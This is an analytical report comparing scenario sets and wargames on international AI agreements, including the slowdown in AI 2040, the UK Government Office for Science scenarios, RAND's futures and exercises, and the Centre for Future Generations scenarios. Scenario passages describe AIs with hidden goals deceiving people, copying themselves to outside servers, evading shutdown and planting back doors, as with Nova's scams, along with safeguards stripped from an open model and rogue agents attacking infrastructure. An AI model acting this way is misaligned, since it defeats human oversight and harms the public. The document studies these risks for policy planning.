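Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to retaliate. Davidson points out that under the slowdown agreement, the same expectation protects a country that cheats. If China catches America secretly racing ahead on AI and destroys its data centres, America will destroy China's, so China may prefer to do nothing.

Suppose China could end the danger by destroying the new compute but would lose a share of its economy by doing so, and that it would risk losing everything if it did nothing. It should act only if it thinks the chance of losing everything is greater than the share it would sacrifice. In the scenario, AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and 85% in 2035. If China stood to lose those shares, the chance of losing everything would have to exceed 20% to justify acting in 2032 and 85% in 2035. The threat therefore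 becomes less credible as the economy comes to depend on AI. Davidson adds that the countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, or the country that cheated could quickly rebuild.

If an intelligence explosion takes days, a government that deliberates for a few days may act too late, and the country that cheated could use the delay to copy its models elsewhere or fly in troops to defend its data centres. A third power would also complicate enforcement. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, neither country alone could stop Europe from racing.

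The opposite danger is that someone uses the switch for another reason. A country that depended less on chips than its rival might destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage, and the critic imagines Beijing worrying about an unstable American president. A forbidden experiment might also be harder to confirm than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts could disagree about the evidence. Kokotajlo answers that using the switch in peacetime would crash both economies, so governments would keep it as a last resort. That argument is persuasive only while both economies depend on AI to a similar degree.

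Forethought's critique suggests some remedies, such as having the owner of a data centre keep its forces out of the host country, or letting a highly reliable AI carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. The second idea would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies. Davidson prefers to limit the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Better software leaks more easily to secret projects and may produce AIs whose reasoning people can't read. But governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones.

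### Is ten years long enough?

The authors estimate a 19–30% chance that AIs take over even under Plan A. People who are more worried about AI prefer Plan S, which would delay building the expert-level AIs that Plan A has to confine.

The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely, but Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to end it within a decade or two. Treaties decay, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project on hidden chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small laboratories train dangerous AIs, and inspectors will then be unable to find everyone who might be cheating. If alignment takes 20 years, the agreement would by then be much harder to enforce.

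### Regulate at home first

In *AI 2040*, nothing important happens in Washington until China agrees. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that this was one of his possible regrets about the scenario. He disagrees with China hawks, who say that America can't regulate AI until it is sure that China will do the same. He thinks America can regulate first, because many Americans want regulation whatever China does and China is more likely to join a system that already works.

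AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the same week, suggests four forms this could take:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models;
- a rule that companies spend, say, 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish;
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research;
- a limit on each company's level of risk, as judged by outside assessors.

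According to AI 2040, an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and use American algorithms. AI 2040 puts America's lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped. If China didn't choose to slow down as well, America could speed up again before it lost the lead.

Domestic rules avoid several of the objections to Plan A. They need no Chinese consent or data centres in Mongolia, and companies could keep most of their algorithms secret. But the project thinks they could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 25% in a race, 45% with domestic regulation and 72% under Plan A.

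It is uncertain whether China would follow. It could inspect and copy a working American system, but it might also use the year to catch up. Congress could, without waiting for China, require two measures that Kokotajlo proposed to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He asked for much more transparency from AI companies and suggested that they cut the share of compute they use for AI research from about half to something like 10%.

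## International coordination in the UK Government Office for Science scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science has published two sets of five scenarios for 2030, which British civil servants use. *AI 2040* follows a single agreement from 2029 to 2040, whereas the office treats cooperation between countries as one of several background conditions and sets it at a different level in each scenario. Only one of the ten scenarios contains a broad agreement on AI, and none names China as a party to an agreement. Neither set is government policy, and the office gives no probabilities in either.

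### How the office sets the level of cooperation

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the full version of the first set. The office wrote it quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and published the full report in April 2025. It grouped an initial list of 27 uncertainties into five critical ones:

- **Capability:** what AI systems can do and how fast they improve.
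- **Ownership, access and constraints:** who controls the systems, and whether chips or data run short.
- **Safety:** whether the systems behave as intended and whether people can understand them.
- **Level and distribution of use:** who uses AI, and for what.
- **Geopolitical context:** whether countries cooperate or come into conflict.

Geopolitical context combines four things: cooperation on AI, cooperation on other problems such as climate change, the amount of conflict in the world, and dependence on global supply chains. It ranges from a world where countries share resources, align their regulations and have less conflict to one where they withhold resources, regulate in different directions and fight more. Because cooperation and conflict are combined in a single range, it cannot represent a treaty between enemies, although the United States and the Soviet Union signed several during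 the Cold War.

Experts then judged which outcomes fit together. They matched high cooperation most strongly with controlled access to AI, safer systems and wide use. They matched low cooperation with less safe systems and with high capability, because powerful AI could plausibly start an arms race. The office used such judgements to decide which combinations to discard. It scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

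### The 2023 set: little cooperation in any future

The highest cooperation score in the first set of scenarios is 3, and only the scenario with the least AI progress reaches it.

Two scenarios score 1. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, international tension disrupts the supply of chips, so open-source developers look for methods that need less compute. In the late 2020s they build highly capable autonomous agents. Because the agents are published openly, anyone can use them for cyberattacks or military purposes, and a series of incidents leads to conflicts between blocs of countries. By 2030 terrorists are using AI to develop biological weapons, but hostility between the blocs makes a joint response difficult.

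In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the obstacle to international cooperation is economic. Countries race to develop AI before their adversaries, and Western countries start making more of their own advanced chips. This leaves rival blocs less dependent on each other, which makes conflict more likely. Cooperation on both AI and climate change is limited.

Two more scenarios score 2. In AI "Wild West", many companies and countries sell moderately capable AI, and criminals use it across borders. Authoritarian states use their commercial systems for espionage. Democracies might agree on common rules, but their values and priorities differ too much from those of other blocs for a global agreement. Governments are also too busy with the crime wave to settle on a long-term plan.

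In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, governments and leading companies say throughout the 2020s that they want to work together, and they make some progress on safety measures. Then a large company releases what it calls an AGI. The system passes the agreed checks, but experts doubt the checks can cover everything it might do. Governments can't agree on how to make this new generation of AI safe, partly because their economies already depend on AI and partly because a few companies hold so much power.

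AI Disappoints scores 3. Progress is slow and investors move on to fusion and quantum computing. By the late 2020s, worsening climate change and AI harms that have become serious enough to act on make governments more willing to collaborate. The office does not describe any resulting agreement. When it showed the five futures to 32 members of the public, they preferred this one because it frightened them least. Cooperation was not among the four factors the facilitators asked them to weigh.

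### The 2026 set: one future with shared standards

For its second set, the Government Office for Science treated the effect of AI on jobs as a separate uncertainty, bringing the total to six. It also renamed the geopolitical uncertainty "global cooperation" and redefined its range. A score of 5 now means that countries still compete and put AI to military use, but agree on standards for governing it and keep supply chains fairly stable. A score of 1 means that rivalry over the most powerful and militarised systems leads to fragmentation and conflict. The new range allows for agreements between rivals, but a 5 in 2026 represents less cooperation than a 5 would have in 2023, so the scores of the two sets are not directly comparable.

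In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because compute and good data are scarce. Cooperation scores a middling 3, but the narrative contains no agreement, and the score reflects a stalemate more than any joint effort. The United States and China keep competing, governments restrict trade in AI inputs, and states launch frequent cyberattacks. Tensions don't escalate much because AI is good at defending against those attacks.

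Open Frontier, which scores 2, has equally modest AI. Progress slows partly because conflict in East Asia and export controls limit the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, and Chinese systems are the usual choice outside the United States and Europe. The world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and Western regulations have little effect on the leading Chinese systems. Rogue AIs have already accumulated resources and evaded shutdown.

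Augmented Growth scores 5. AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, and earlier accidents and malicious use have pushed governments to cooperate. Allies including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) have adopted shared safety standards for the most capable systems. More widely, countries only partly obey international baselines, and red lines require human involvement in most military uses of AI.

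Even here, governments find it hard to confirm who is complying, and they increasingly suspect some countries of subverting the rules. The office does not say who runs the standards, what limits they contain or whether China has accepted any of them. It says dangerous systems might still spread in the 2030s because the safety measures are hard to enforce globally.

Transformation Economy has the same level of AI capability but a low cooperation score of 1, which reflects dependence more than conflict. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and many countries rely on foreign AI for productivity and defence. These countries' access to the best systems sometimes depends on their geopolitical alignment, and trade imbalances leave Britain with little bargaining power.

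Take-Off also scores 1, for a different reason. From 2029 the best AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the resulting arms race is as tense as the Cold War. China has nationalised its AI companies, while the leading American ones have partnered with the US government. States behave recklessly because even a small lead might let one of them disable another's defences with cyberattacks. Rival AI alliances have multiplied. The only cooperation the scenario describes in detail is among the Five Eyes, whose other members get limited access to the best American systems several months after the US does.

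The leading AI in Take-Off has secretly acquired goals of its own. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the danger because of the race and the AI's skilful deception. In *AI 2027*, a similar leak prompts foreign governments to demand a pause.

| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | State of coordination in 2030 | Any agreement or institution |
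|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 set** | | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Incidents and conflicts between blocs | None |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | Economic and technological race | None |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Blocs divided by values and priorities | None |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 2 | Some progress, then disagreement over AGI | Agreed safety checks, with no named body |
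| AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | Growing willingness to collaborate | None |
| **2026 set** | | | | |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Competition without much escalation | None |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | American and Chinese spheres of influence | None |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Allies cooperate; others comply in part | Shared safety standards; red lines on military AI |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Many countries depend on American AI | None |
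| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | Arms race between blocs | Early access to American AI for the Five Eyes |

### Worse evidence, but a higher top score

The office based its first set of scenarios on fairly hopeful evidence. At the 2023 summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had just endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on managing AI risks together. All 193 UNESCO members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics two years earlier.

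By 2026 the Government Office for Science judged that cooperation on AI was increasingly fragmented and that global tensions were at their highest since the aftermath of the Second World War. It cited the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and a shift in American policy from safety towards growth. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the joint declaration of the 2025 AI summit.

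The office calls Take-Off the successor to Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, and gave it a cooperation score of 1, down from its predecessor's 2, because the AI race is now a main theme. The office also stopped counting cooperation on climate change as part of the geopolitical uncertainty, so climate change no longer brings governments together as it did in AI Disappoints. In the first report, export controls and national chip industries featured in a "wildcard", the office's term for an extreme event that is possible but unlikely by 2030. In the 2026 set, three of the five scenarios include trade or export controls as ordinary features.

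The highest cooperation score rose from 3 to 5, even though the office's evidence about actual cooperation was getting worse. The office had left largely favourable futures out of the first set because most of the experts it consulted thought that reaching one would take government action, which the scenarios exclude. In 2026 it wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities, so it added Augmented Growth, the most cooperative future in the set.

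### Do powerful AI and strong cooperation ever occur together?

Of the ten futures, the four that score 4 or 5 for capability all score 2 or lower for cooperation. Augmented Growth comes closest to combining high capability with high cooperation. Its capability score is only 3, but its AI roughly meets the office's definition of AGI, which is human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks.

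The office therefore depicts AGI alongside shared rules, but it never combines strong cooperation with AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as the AI in Take-Off does. The AI in Augmented Growth far outperforms experts only in certain fields, such as software engineering and mathematics. It does a large part of AI research, but shortages of compute and data limit what it can achieve. No country is about to gain a decisive lead, which removes the main reason the president in *AI 2027* refuses to negotiate.

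In October 2023, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* contrasted two worlds to show why context matters. One had high global cooperation and a few tightly controlled, highly capable models. The other was fractured and had many less capable open-source models. The fractured world resembles the scenarios AI "Wild West" and, in the later set, Open Frontier. Neither set includes a scenario based on the cooperative world.

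The office could easily have included a scenario with both high capability and high cooperation. If each of the original five uncertainties is either high or low, 8 of the 32 combinations have both. Advanced AI on a Knife Edge was an obvious candidate because it met the three conditions that the experts had matched with high cooperation: a few companies control its AI, its safety score is 4, and nearly everyone uses the technology. Only its high capability suggested low cooperation, but the office gave it a 2 for cooperation.

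The experts' reason for separating powerful AI from cooperation was also tentative. They thought it plausible that such AI would start an arms race, but the Government Office for Science added in 2026 that it could instead "mobilise cooperation". Poor security might also encourage cooperation. A future with both powerful AI and cooperation is therefore compatible with the office's own evidence. Its absence from the first set of scenarios probably reflects the decision to leave out favourable futures, and is not a finding that the combination is impossible.

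A department that tests its plans only against these ten futures never has to consider what Britain would do under an agreement on AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. That includes which British data centres inspectors could enter and how much compute Britain should ask for. Officials might also come to think that powerful AI rules out cooperation, because no scenario they have seen includes both.

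### Why the sets cannot explain what causes an agreement

Accidents and malicious use bring governments together in the Augmented Growth narrative, and climate change helps do so in AI Disappoints. But the office chose each combination of outcomes before writing the narrative, so a cause only has to make the chosen level of cooperation believable, even if it would be too weak to produce it.

The same causes appear in other scenarios without leading to cooperation. Open Frontier has rogue AIs that evade shutdown, and Unpredictable Advanced AI has terrorists developing biological weapons, but cooperation stays low in both. Transformation Economy is the closest comparison to Augmented Growth because its AI is equally capable and serious malicious use also persists, yet only one of the two has shared standards. The scenarios therefore provide support both for and against the idea that a disaster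 would lead to a treaty.

In its first report, the Government Office for Science recommended building international cooperation as a "low regret" action, meaning one worth taking in any future. It repeated the recommendation for all five scenarios. The advice may well be right, but the scenarios could hardly have contradicted it. No scenario in the first set has much cooperation, so none shows an agreement that fails, leaves Britain much worse off or helps a country to cheat. Augmented Growth partly fills that gap by including suspected violations.

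The office is more helpful on timing. It suggests setting up cooperative arrangements before AI has large economic effects, because competition makes agreement harder afterwards. It also notes that slow progress could make a global consensus easier but might tempt governments to give the subject less attention. These judgements are reasonable, and researchers could examine them further in a forecast or a wargame.

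International cooperation also cannot be entirely a background condition for the British government, which would have to take part in it. The scenarios are meant to leave out British policy, but in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes have agreed on safety standards. Britain is a member, so its government must have helped negotiate the standards or at least accepted them.

Officials can overcome some of this with backcasting, another exercise the office recommends. They describe a future they want, such as a working agreement in 2030, and reason backwards to the steps that would have to come first. They then separate the steps Britain controls from those it can only influence. This requires them to explain how cooperation would come about, although their answer depends on their own knowledge of Washington and Beijing.

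### Testing a policy against a world with no agreement

A British department may benefit more from knowing which of its plans would fail without a treaty than from knowing what would cause one. The scenario sets are well suited to identifying such plans. Officials test a proposed policy against each future by asking what helps or hinders it, who gains and loses, and what they would need to change now.

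Suppose the health department wants hospitals to buy only AI tools that have passed tests under an international safety standard. In Augmented Growth, it could accept test results from allied countries. In Transformation Economy, it would have to test the tools itself or trust the two American companies that supply nearly all of them. In Open Frontier, many of the cheapest tools would come from Chinese developers over whom Western rules have little influence. In Take-Off, Britain would get the best systems late, and its tests might miss goals that an AI was hiding. The department would therefore need its own testers in most of these scenarios, and foreign certificates would be enough only in Augmented Growth.

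The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted three of the 2026 scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. According to the Government Office for Science, the department assumed highly capable AI and checked the scenarios in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. It also redefined global cooperation as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. That version is more useful for planning a health service, but it leaves out whether the great powers reach a deal.

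The office also recommends testing plans against shocks, and both of its reports give universal support for industry safety standards as an example of an unexpected event. Officials could use this exercise to explore the future that the scenario sets leave out, by supposing that the United States and China sign a treaty midway through the Take-Off scenario and asking what the UK would need to have ready.

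## Agreements in other sets of alternative futures

Agreements get more attention in three sets of futures from outside the British government. In one of RAND's eight futures, the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale AI malfunction. The Centre for Future Generations describes several deals between the United States and China, with dates and terms. A Canadian workshop included no agreements in its futures but discussed what cooperation each future would require.

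### RAND's eight futures

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible futures by how many actors are close to building AGI and by who gains from it. The team drafted the futures from published work, then tested and revised them through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They looked for the outcomes with the largest consequences rather than the most likely ones.

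| | AGI strengthens the US | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The Corked Bottle starts with a close race among several actors. An AI then malfunctions on a large scale and, according to a summary on geopolitic.ro (2025), the world responds by halting AGI development. Pavel and colleagues define a halt as a future in which no actor pursues the technology to maturity because the risk seems too great. Under that definition, fear of AGI is enough to cause a halt, with or without a treaty.

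Fear alone would be a weak basis for a halt, because the least frightened developer could end it. Suppose ten developers are able to build AGI, and each independently has a 5% chance of deciding that it can do so safely. The chance that all ten hold back is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Progress in safety research would make the halt harder to keep because it would give developers a reason to resume. Governments that wanted a lasting halt would therefore need some way to check each other's compliance.

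Cold War 2 starts with the same kind of race as The Corked Bottle, but without the malfunction that stops it there. The United States loses its clear economic and military edge over China, and the two confront each other over Taiwan and the South China Sea with automated weapons that could start a war by mistake. Many people fear such a war, but neither government thinks it can let the other gain an advantage. Each develops AGI as fast as it can while trying to deny the other research and resources, and they end up roughly equal.

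In The New '90s, the United States leads all other countries, so it has little need to bargain. This is close to the position Aschenbrenner wanted it to reach before offering China a deal. Mushroom Cloud Computing is the other future with a single leader and a halt, and in it war ends development.

Another agreement in RAND's set is directed against China. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States and the EU adopt a common approach to governing AGI. They deploy AGI quickly in both markets and deny their adversaries the chips and data needed to build it. The United States can't cut off the chips alone because allies control much of the supply chain, which gives middle powers some leverage. Pavel and colleagues note that a falling-out among the allies could undermine the arrangement.

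The table has two rows and one column for halts, so two of the eight futures are halts. Pavel and colleagues also considered an outcome in which AGI strengthens the United States and its adversaries equally, but they included it in the first two columns because one side usually gains more. The table therefore has no separate column for a lasting balance between equals, the situation in which Washington and Moscow signed their arms treaties.

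### Diplomacy: from a $140,000 theft to a treaty

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives each of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios two endings. International agreement is the main theme of only one scenario, Diplomacy, but governments also make deals in two of the others.

In Diplomacy, some preparation comes before the accident. In 2026 an American company publishes evidence that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. The findings worry experts but have little effect on policymakers. That September, Britain and Canada host a summit on AI security. They don't formally invite China, but many leading Chinese researchers attend. A working group starts developing ways to verify future treaties.

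The accident happens in late 2027. FrontierAI, the leading American company, has released a personal agent called Nova, which earlier planted back doors in the company's systems while helping engineers improve security. When a user presses Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency, it finds one of its back doors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. The copies take about $140,000 before FrontierAI, the US military's Cyber Command and cloud companies shut them down. The sum is small, but the public can understand the incident far more easily than a research paper, and within weeks AI safety is at the top of the diplomatic agenda.

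Three agreements follow:

- In early 2028, governments meeting in Washington agree to pool money for alignment research and to set up a Global AI Security Institute in London. The European Commission pledges 35% of the compute in its new "gigafactories" to safety and security research. Plans for a UN monitoring agency remain vague.
- In early 2029, an American company called EthosAI says it can't make its newest model safe to release and asks both governments to ban such models. The US and Chinese presidents, using a hotline set up after the Nova theft, agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models and to improve data-centre security. They also ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations.
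- By late 2031, in the ending called Licensed Utopia, the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI.

The 2029 deal does not restrict AI development inside companies and armed forces. Neither president is willing to stop this work, because neither can rule out a secret project on the other side. Public releases are much easier to monitor.

Under the 2031 treaty, companies may develop models up to a capability threshold, which member states review each year and can raise by a supermajority. Licensed companies must use standard alignment techniques and accept audits and on-site inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also pay a fee and a 25% AI tax, which the member states share out according to population and development needs. After a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model in 2032, the EU proposes keeping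 all licensed models in secure public facilities, but other governments and the companies resist.

This treaty is the only deal in the set that meets the Centre's definition of a multilateral safety agreement. It comes after researchers have made the technical problem much easier. In October 2029 FrontierAI finds a way to detect deception inside a model, and six months later researchers announce a way to correct it. Governments then negotiate over who may build AI that they believe is safe and who shares the profits, which requires much less of them than a treaty to stop development would.

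In the other ending, Unstable Pause, no one makes the discovery, and the 2029 deal hinders safety research. Because companies can't release their best models, outside researchers can study only weaker ones, which may not be capable enough to hide deception. In 2031, after weeks of consultation, a new US president announces that FrontierAI may run a limited number of AI researchers in sealed government data centres for a year, and China follows within days. Both endings have the same accident and the same first two agreements, so better diplomacy doesn't explain why only one leads to a treaty.

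### Deals made under pressure

In the Centre's Arms Race scenario, the United States and China both run large military AI projects. In July 2028 China's president, who fears that the United States is about to pull far ahead, proposes that both countries pause military AI and links the offer to China's actions towards Taiwan. Britain and India try to mediate. The United States refuses because it has no reliable way to verify a pause.

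In one ending, China invades Taiwan a month later. In the other, Multipolar World, it blockades the island and threatens nuclear action, and the US president makes concessions. Both countries pause selected military AI programmes. China lifts key tariffs on American exports and guarantees access to critical minerals, while the United States adds no further export controls on AI hardware and agrees not to target Chinese infrastructure. Verification has not improved since July, when the United States gave its absence as the reason for refusing, but another refusal might now lead to nuclear war.

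The EU and several neutral countries then organise the monitoring that the deal lacks. They station auditors at major data centres and chip plants, and use satellite images, tamper-evident cameras and hardware tracking. After each new crisis, the two rivals reluctantly give the monitors more authority. The EU argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, and gets permission to build its own advanced AI under joint American and Chinese oversight. Because ordinary use of AI has become hard to tell apart from secret training, governments severely restrict commercial AI, and markets fall further.

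In Decentralised Mayhem, one ending of a scenario called The Plateau, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open model in December 2027, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. In response, the United States, the EU and China have hurriedly passed matching laws by mid-2028 against publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the largest model of 2024 had already used over four times that many. Governments can't recall the copies that criminals already have, and the next AI summit attracts mostly Western countries.

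In the Centre's Take-off scenario, a worse incident than the Nova theft leads to less cooperation on AI. In 2029 terrorists use an open Chinese model to help create a virus and release it at an airport, killing a few travellers. Governments tighten controls on biology laboratories and monitor wastewater, but don't agree to limit AI. By then, companies in both countries have released superintelligent systems and the economy is booming, whereas the Nova theft came shortly after the product's launch. This difference in timing could plausibly explain the weaker cooperation, but the scenarios can't test that because the same writers chose both the incidents and the responses.

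### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing what advanced AI could mean for national security. Their hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

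In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined three uncertainties about AI in 2030: its capabilities, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They chose five scenarios from 30 combinations, favouring extreme ones that governments tend to neglect.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Cooperation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but widely used | Rules for autonomous weapons; some coordination on misuse |
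| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI | Monitoring of research; a way to pause everywhere |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Measures to prevent war between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Shared decisions about its use |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | A ban beforehand; joint emergency plans |

None of the five futures includes an agreement in force, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention two variants that do. In one, a global ban holds AI just short of AGI. They think the ban would be hard to maintain but could bring great prosperity, with less danger than a plateau that the next breakthrough might end. In the other, several governments jointly control the only superintelligence through an international organisation.

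They argue that joint control could protect even the citizens of established democracies. A president or chief executive with the only superintelligence might overpower courts and parliaments, but would find it harder to overpower other military powers that shared control. If they are right, the leading country's citizens have a reason to want an agreement, though its president has a reason to avoid one.

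Participants saw international cooperation as necessary in most of the scenarios. Those discussing rogue superintelligence thought preventing it through international agreements was more important than any plan to respond afterwards. They suggested that less advanced AIs could monitor compliance with a machine-readable agreement, even between adversaries. The group discussing two state-controlled superintelligences wanted the rivals to share information and verify compliance. In the closing session, one participant said that mutual assured destruction is "just mutual destruction" unless discussion creates the assurance, but also that mutual disarmament won't happen.

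The group that imagined an American monopoly on superintelligence worried that the owner might sign an agreement, pretend to destroy the AI and continue in secret. In the group that imagined a Chinese monopoly, some members called that outcome "the worst thing that could possibly happen", while several saw the United States as an ally whose values reduced the danger. Canada might therefore find it harder to act as a neutral inspector than the EU does in Multipolar World, where relations between the EU and the United States have already broken down.

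Cass-Beggs and da Mota see a different role for countries such as Canada. The most important agreements need the governments with authority over the leading AI companies, but if those governments won't cooperate yet, other countries can prepare agreements for them to join later. Participants suggested monitoring AI capabilities internationally, with agreed measures and planned responses when an AI crosses a threshold. The report also recommends monitoring incidents and coordinating emergency plans, which might include isolating a data centre or shutting down parts of the internet. Canada could start at home by protecting whistleblowers, strengthening its cyber defences and keeping essential records offline.

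### Accidents, preparation and middle powers

Governments make some kind of deal on AI in four of the Centre's ten endings, counting the matching laws in Decentralised Mayhem. The Centre added one of the four, Multipolar World, after outside experts suggested that the Arms Race scenario, which originally led only to acute conflict, could lead to a longer standoff. The Canadian set has no deals because Cass-Beggs and da Mota treated agreements as possible responses to the scenarios. RAND's set has the agreement among allies and a halt that might not need a treaty. None of these counts is an estimate of how likely a deal is.

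The sets are more useful for comparing how sudden shocks and patient diplomacy contribute to agreements. The malfunction RAND describes leads directly to a halt. In Diplomacy, the Nova theft creates the political will for an agreement, but the verification group founded a year earlier still has no mature technology when the two presidents need it in 2029. They settle for limits on releases. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare before a crisis because ideas that look politically impossible can suddenly become acceptable, as in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Diplomacy suggests that a year or two of preparation may not be enough.

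Each set gives middle powers a role that suits its likely readers. RAND, writing for American policymakers, makes them partners in restricting chips. In the Brussels think tank's set, the EU funds safety research and sends inspectors. The Canadian report recommends that smaller countries draft agreements for larger ones. The sets also share advisers, so they are not fully independent. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and RAND's Jeff Alstott all commented on the Centre's drafts, and Pavel and colleagues thank Alstott for supporting their report.

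Even in the Centre's scenarios, middle powers have limited influence over the two rivals. European governments help pay for safety research in Diplomacy, but they are not parties to the 2029 deal and have no vote when Washington and Beijing loosen it in 2031. The EU has more power in Multipolar World because both rivals need someone else to inspect their data centres.

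## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In the "Day After AGI" exercises, RAND writes the crisis and the players decide how the United States responds, whereas in a scenario set the writers decide how each government reacts. Some of the players have held senior government posts, and none of them play China. When the crisis was a rogue AI, every group wanted to work with China. When it was a Chinese programme to build AGI, the players disagreed about whether to try to outpace China or reach an agreement with it.

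### How a session works

Before RAND applied its "Day After" method to AGI, it used the method to study nuclear proliferation and then, in 1995, information warfare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an imagined conflict at the turn of the century, centred on an Iranian threat to Saudi Arabia. The team ran the exercise six times in five months, revising it along the way.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the exercise. Between 10 and 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Each player represents a department but doesn't have to imitate its real head.

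In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. The players ask questions, agree on what the United States should try to achieve, and discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared. By the second turn, the crisis has usually worsened. The players advise the president again and reconsider their earlier advice, and some groups finish by working out what the government could have done beforehand. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

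Each crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that American politics, foreign relations and the weaknesses of computer systems are much as they are today, except where the briefing differs. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then identify the questions on which decisions depended and the capabilities and prewritten plans, or "playbooks", that players wished they had. RAND chose this approach because it thinks the effects of AGI are too uncertain for Washington to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance, and it expects policy to develop through crises.

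RAND now reports hundreds of sessions on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page, up from the 52 that Girven had counted by October 2025. Four published reports cover 26 sessions, at most about an eighth of the total: six of Two Moonshots, four of Robot Insurgency, six of Cyber Surprise and ten of Viral Uplift. Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift are useful to compare because the danger comes from a different source in each.

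### Two Moonshots: outpace China or reach an "entente"

In another *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a crisis that begins when American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks the US government for direct support because its AI has reached what the company considers AGI.

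The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Some options would have sped up American AI but made relations with China less stable. How seriously players took these options depended on how large and lasting an advantage they expected the first country with AGI to gain.

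Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or act against China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach what RAND calls an "entente" with China. The word suggests something looser than a treaty with inspectors, like the Entente Cordiale of 1904, in which Britain and France settled their colonial quarrels without promising to defend each other. RAND's main findings don't include how many players were on each side.

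A person's judgements about the danger of AGI and the advantage of getting it first can conflict. A player who thinks AGI is dangerous but gives no lasting advantage can easily recommend a deal, because a broken promise would do little damage. A player who thinks AGI is safe and decisive will want to race. A player who thinks it is both dangerous and decisive is in the hardest position, with the most to gain from an agreement and the most to lose if China cheats. Many people who write about AI treaties hold this view, including the *AI 2040* team, which is why that plan relies so heavily on inspections.

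Players also disagreed about how much time they had, even though they all worked from the same briefing. Predd and colleagues trace this to different definitions of AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The differing definitions would also cause trouble in a negotiation, because an agreement to stop short of AGI needs a definition that both governments accept and can test.

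### Robot Insurgency: who launched the attack?

Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts life across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators confirm that it was autonomous AI agents, which have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

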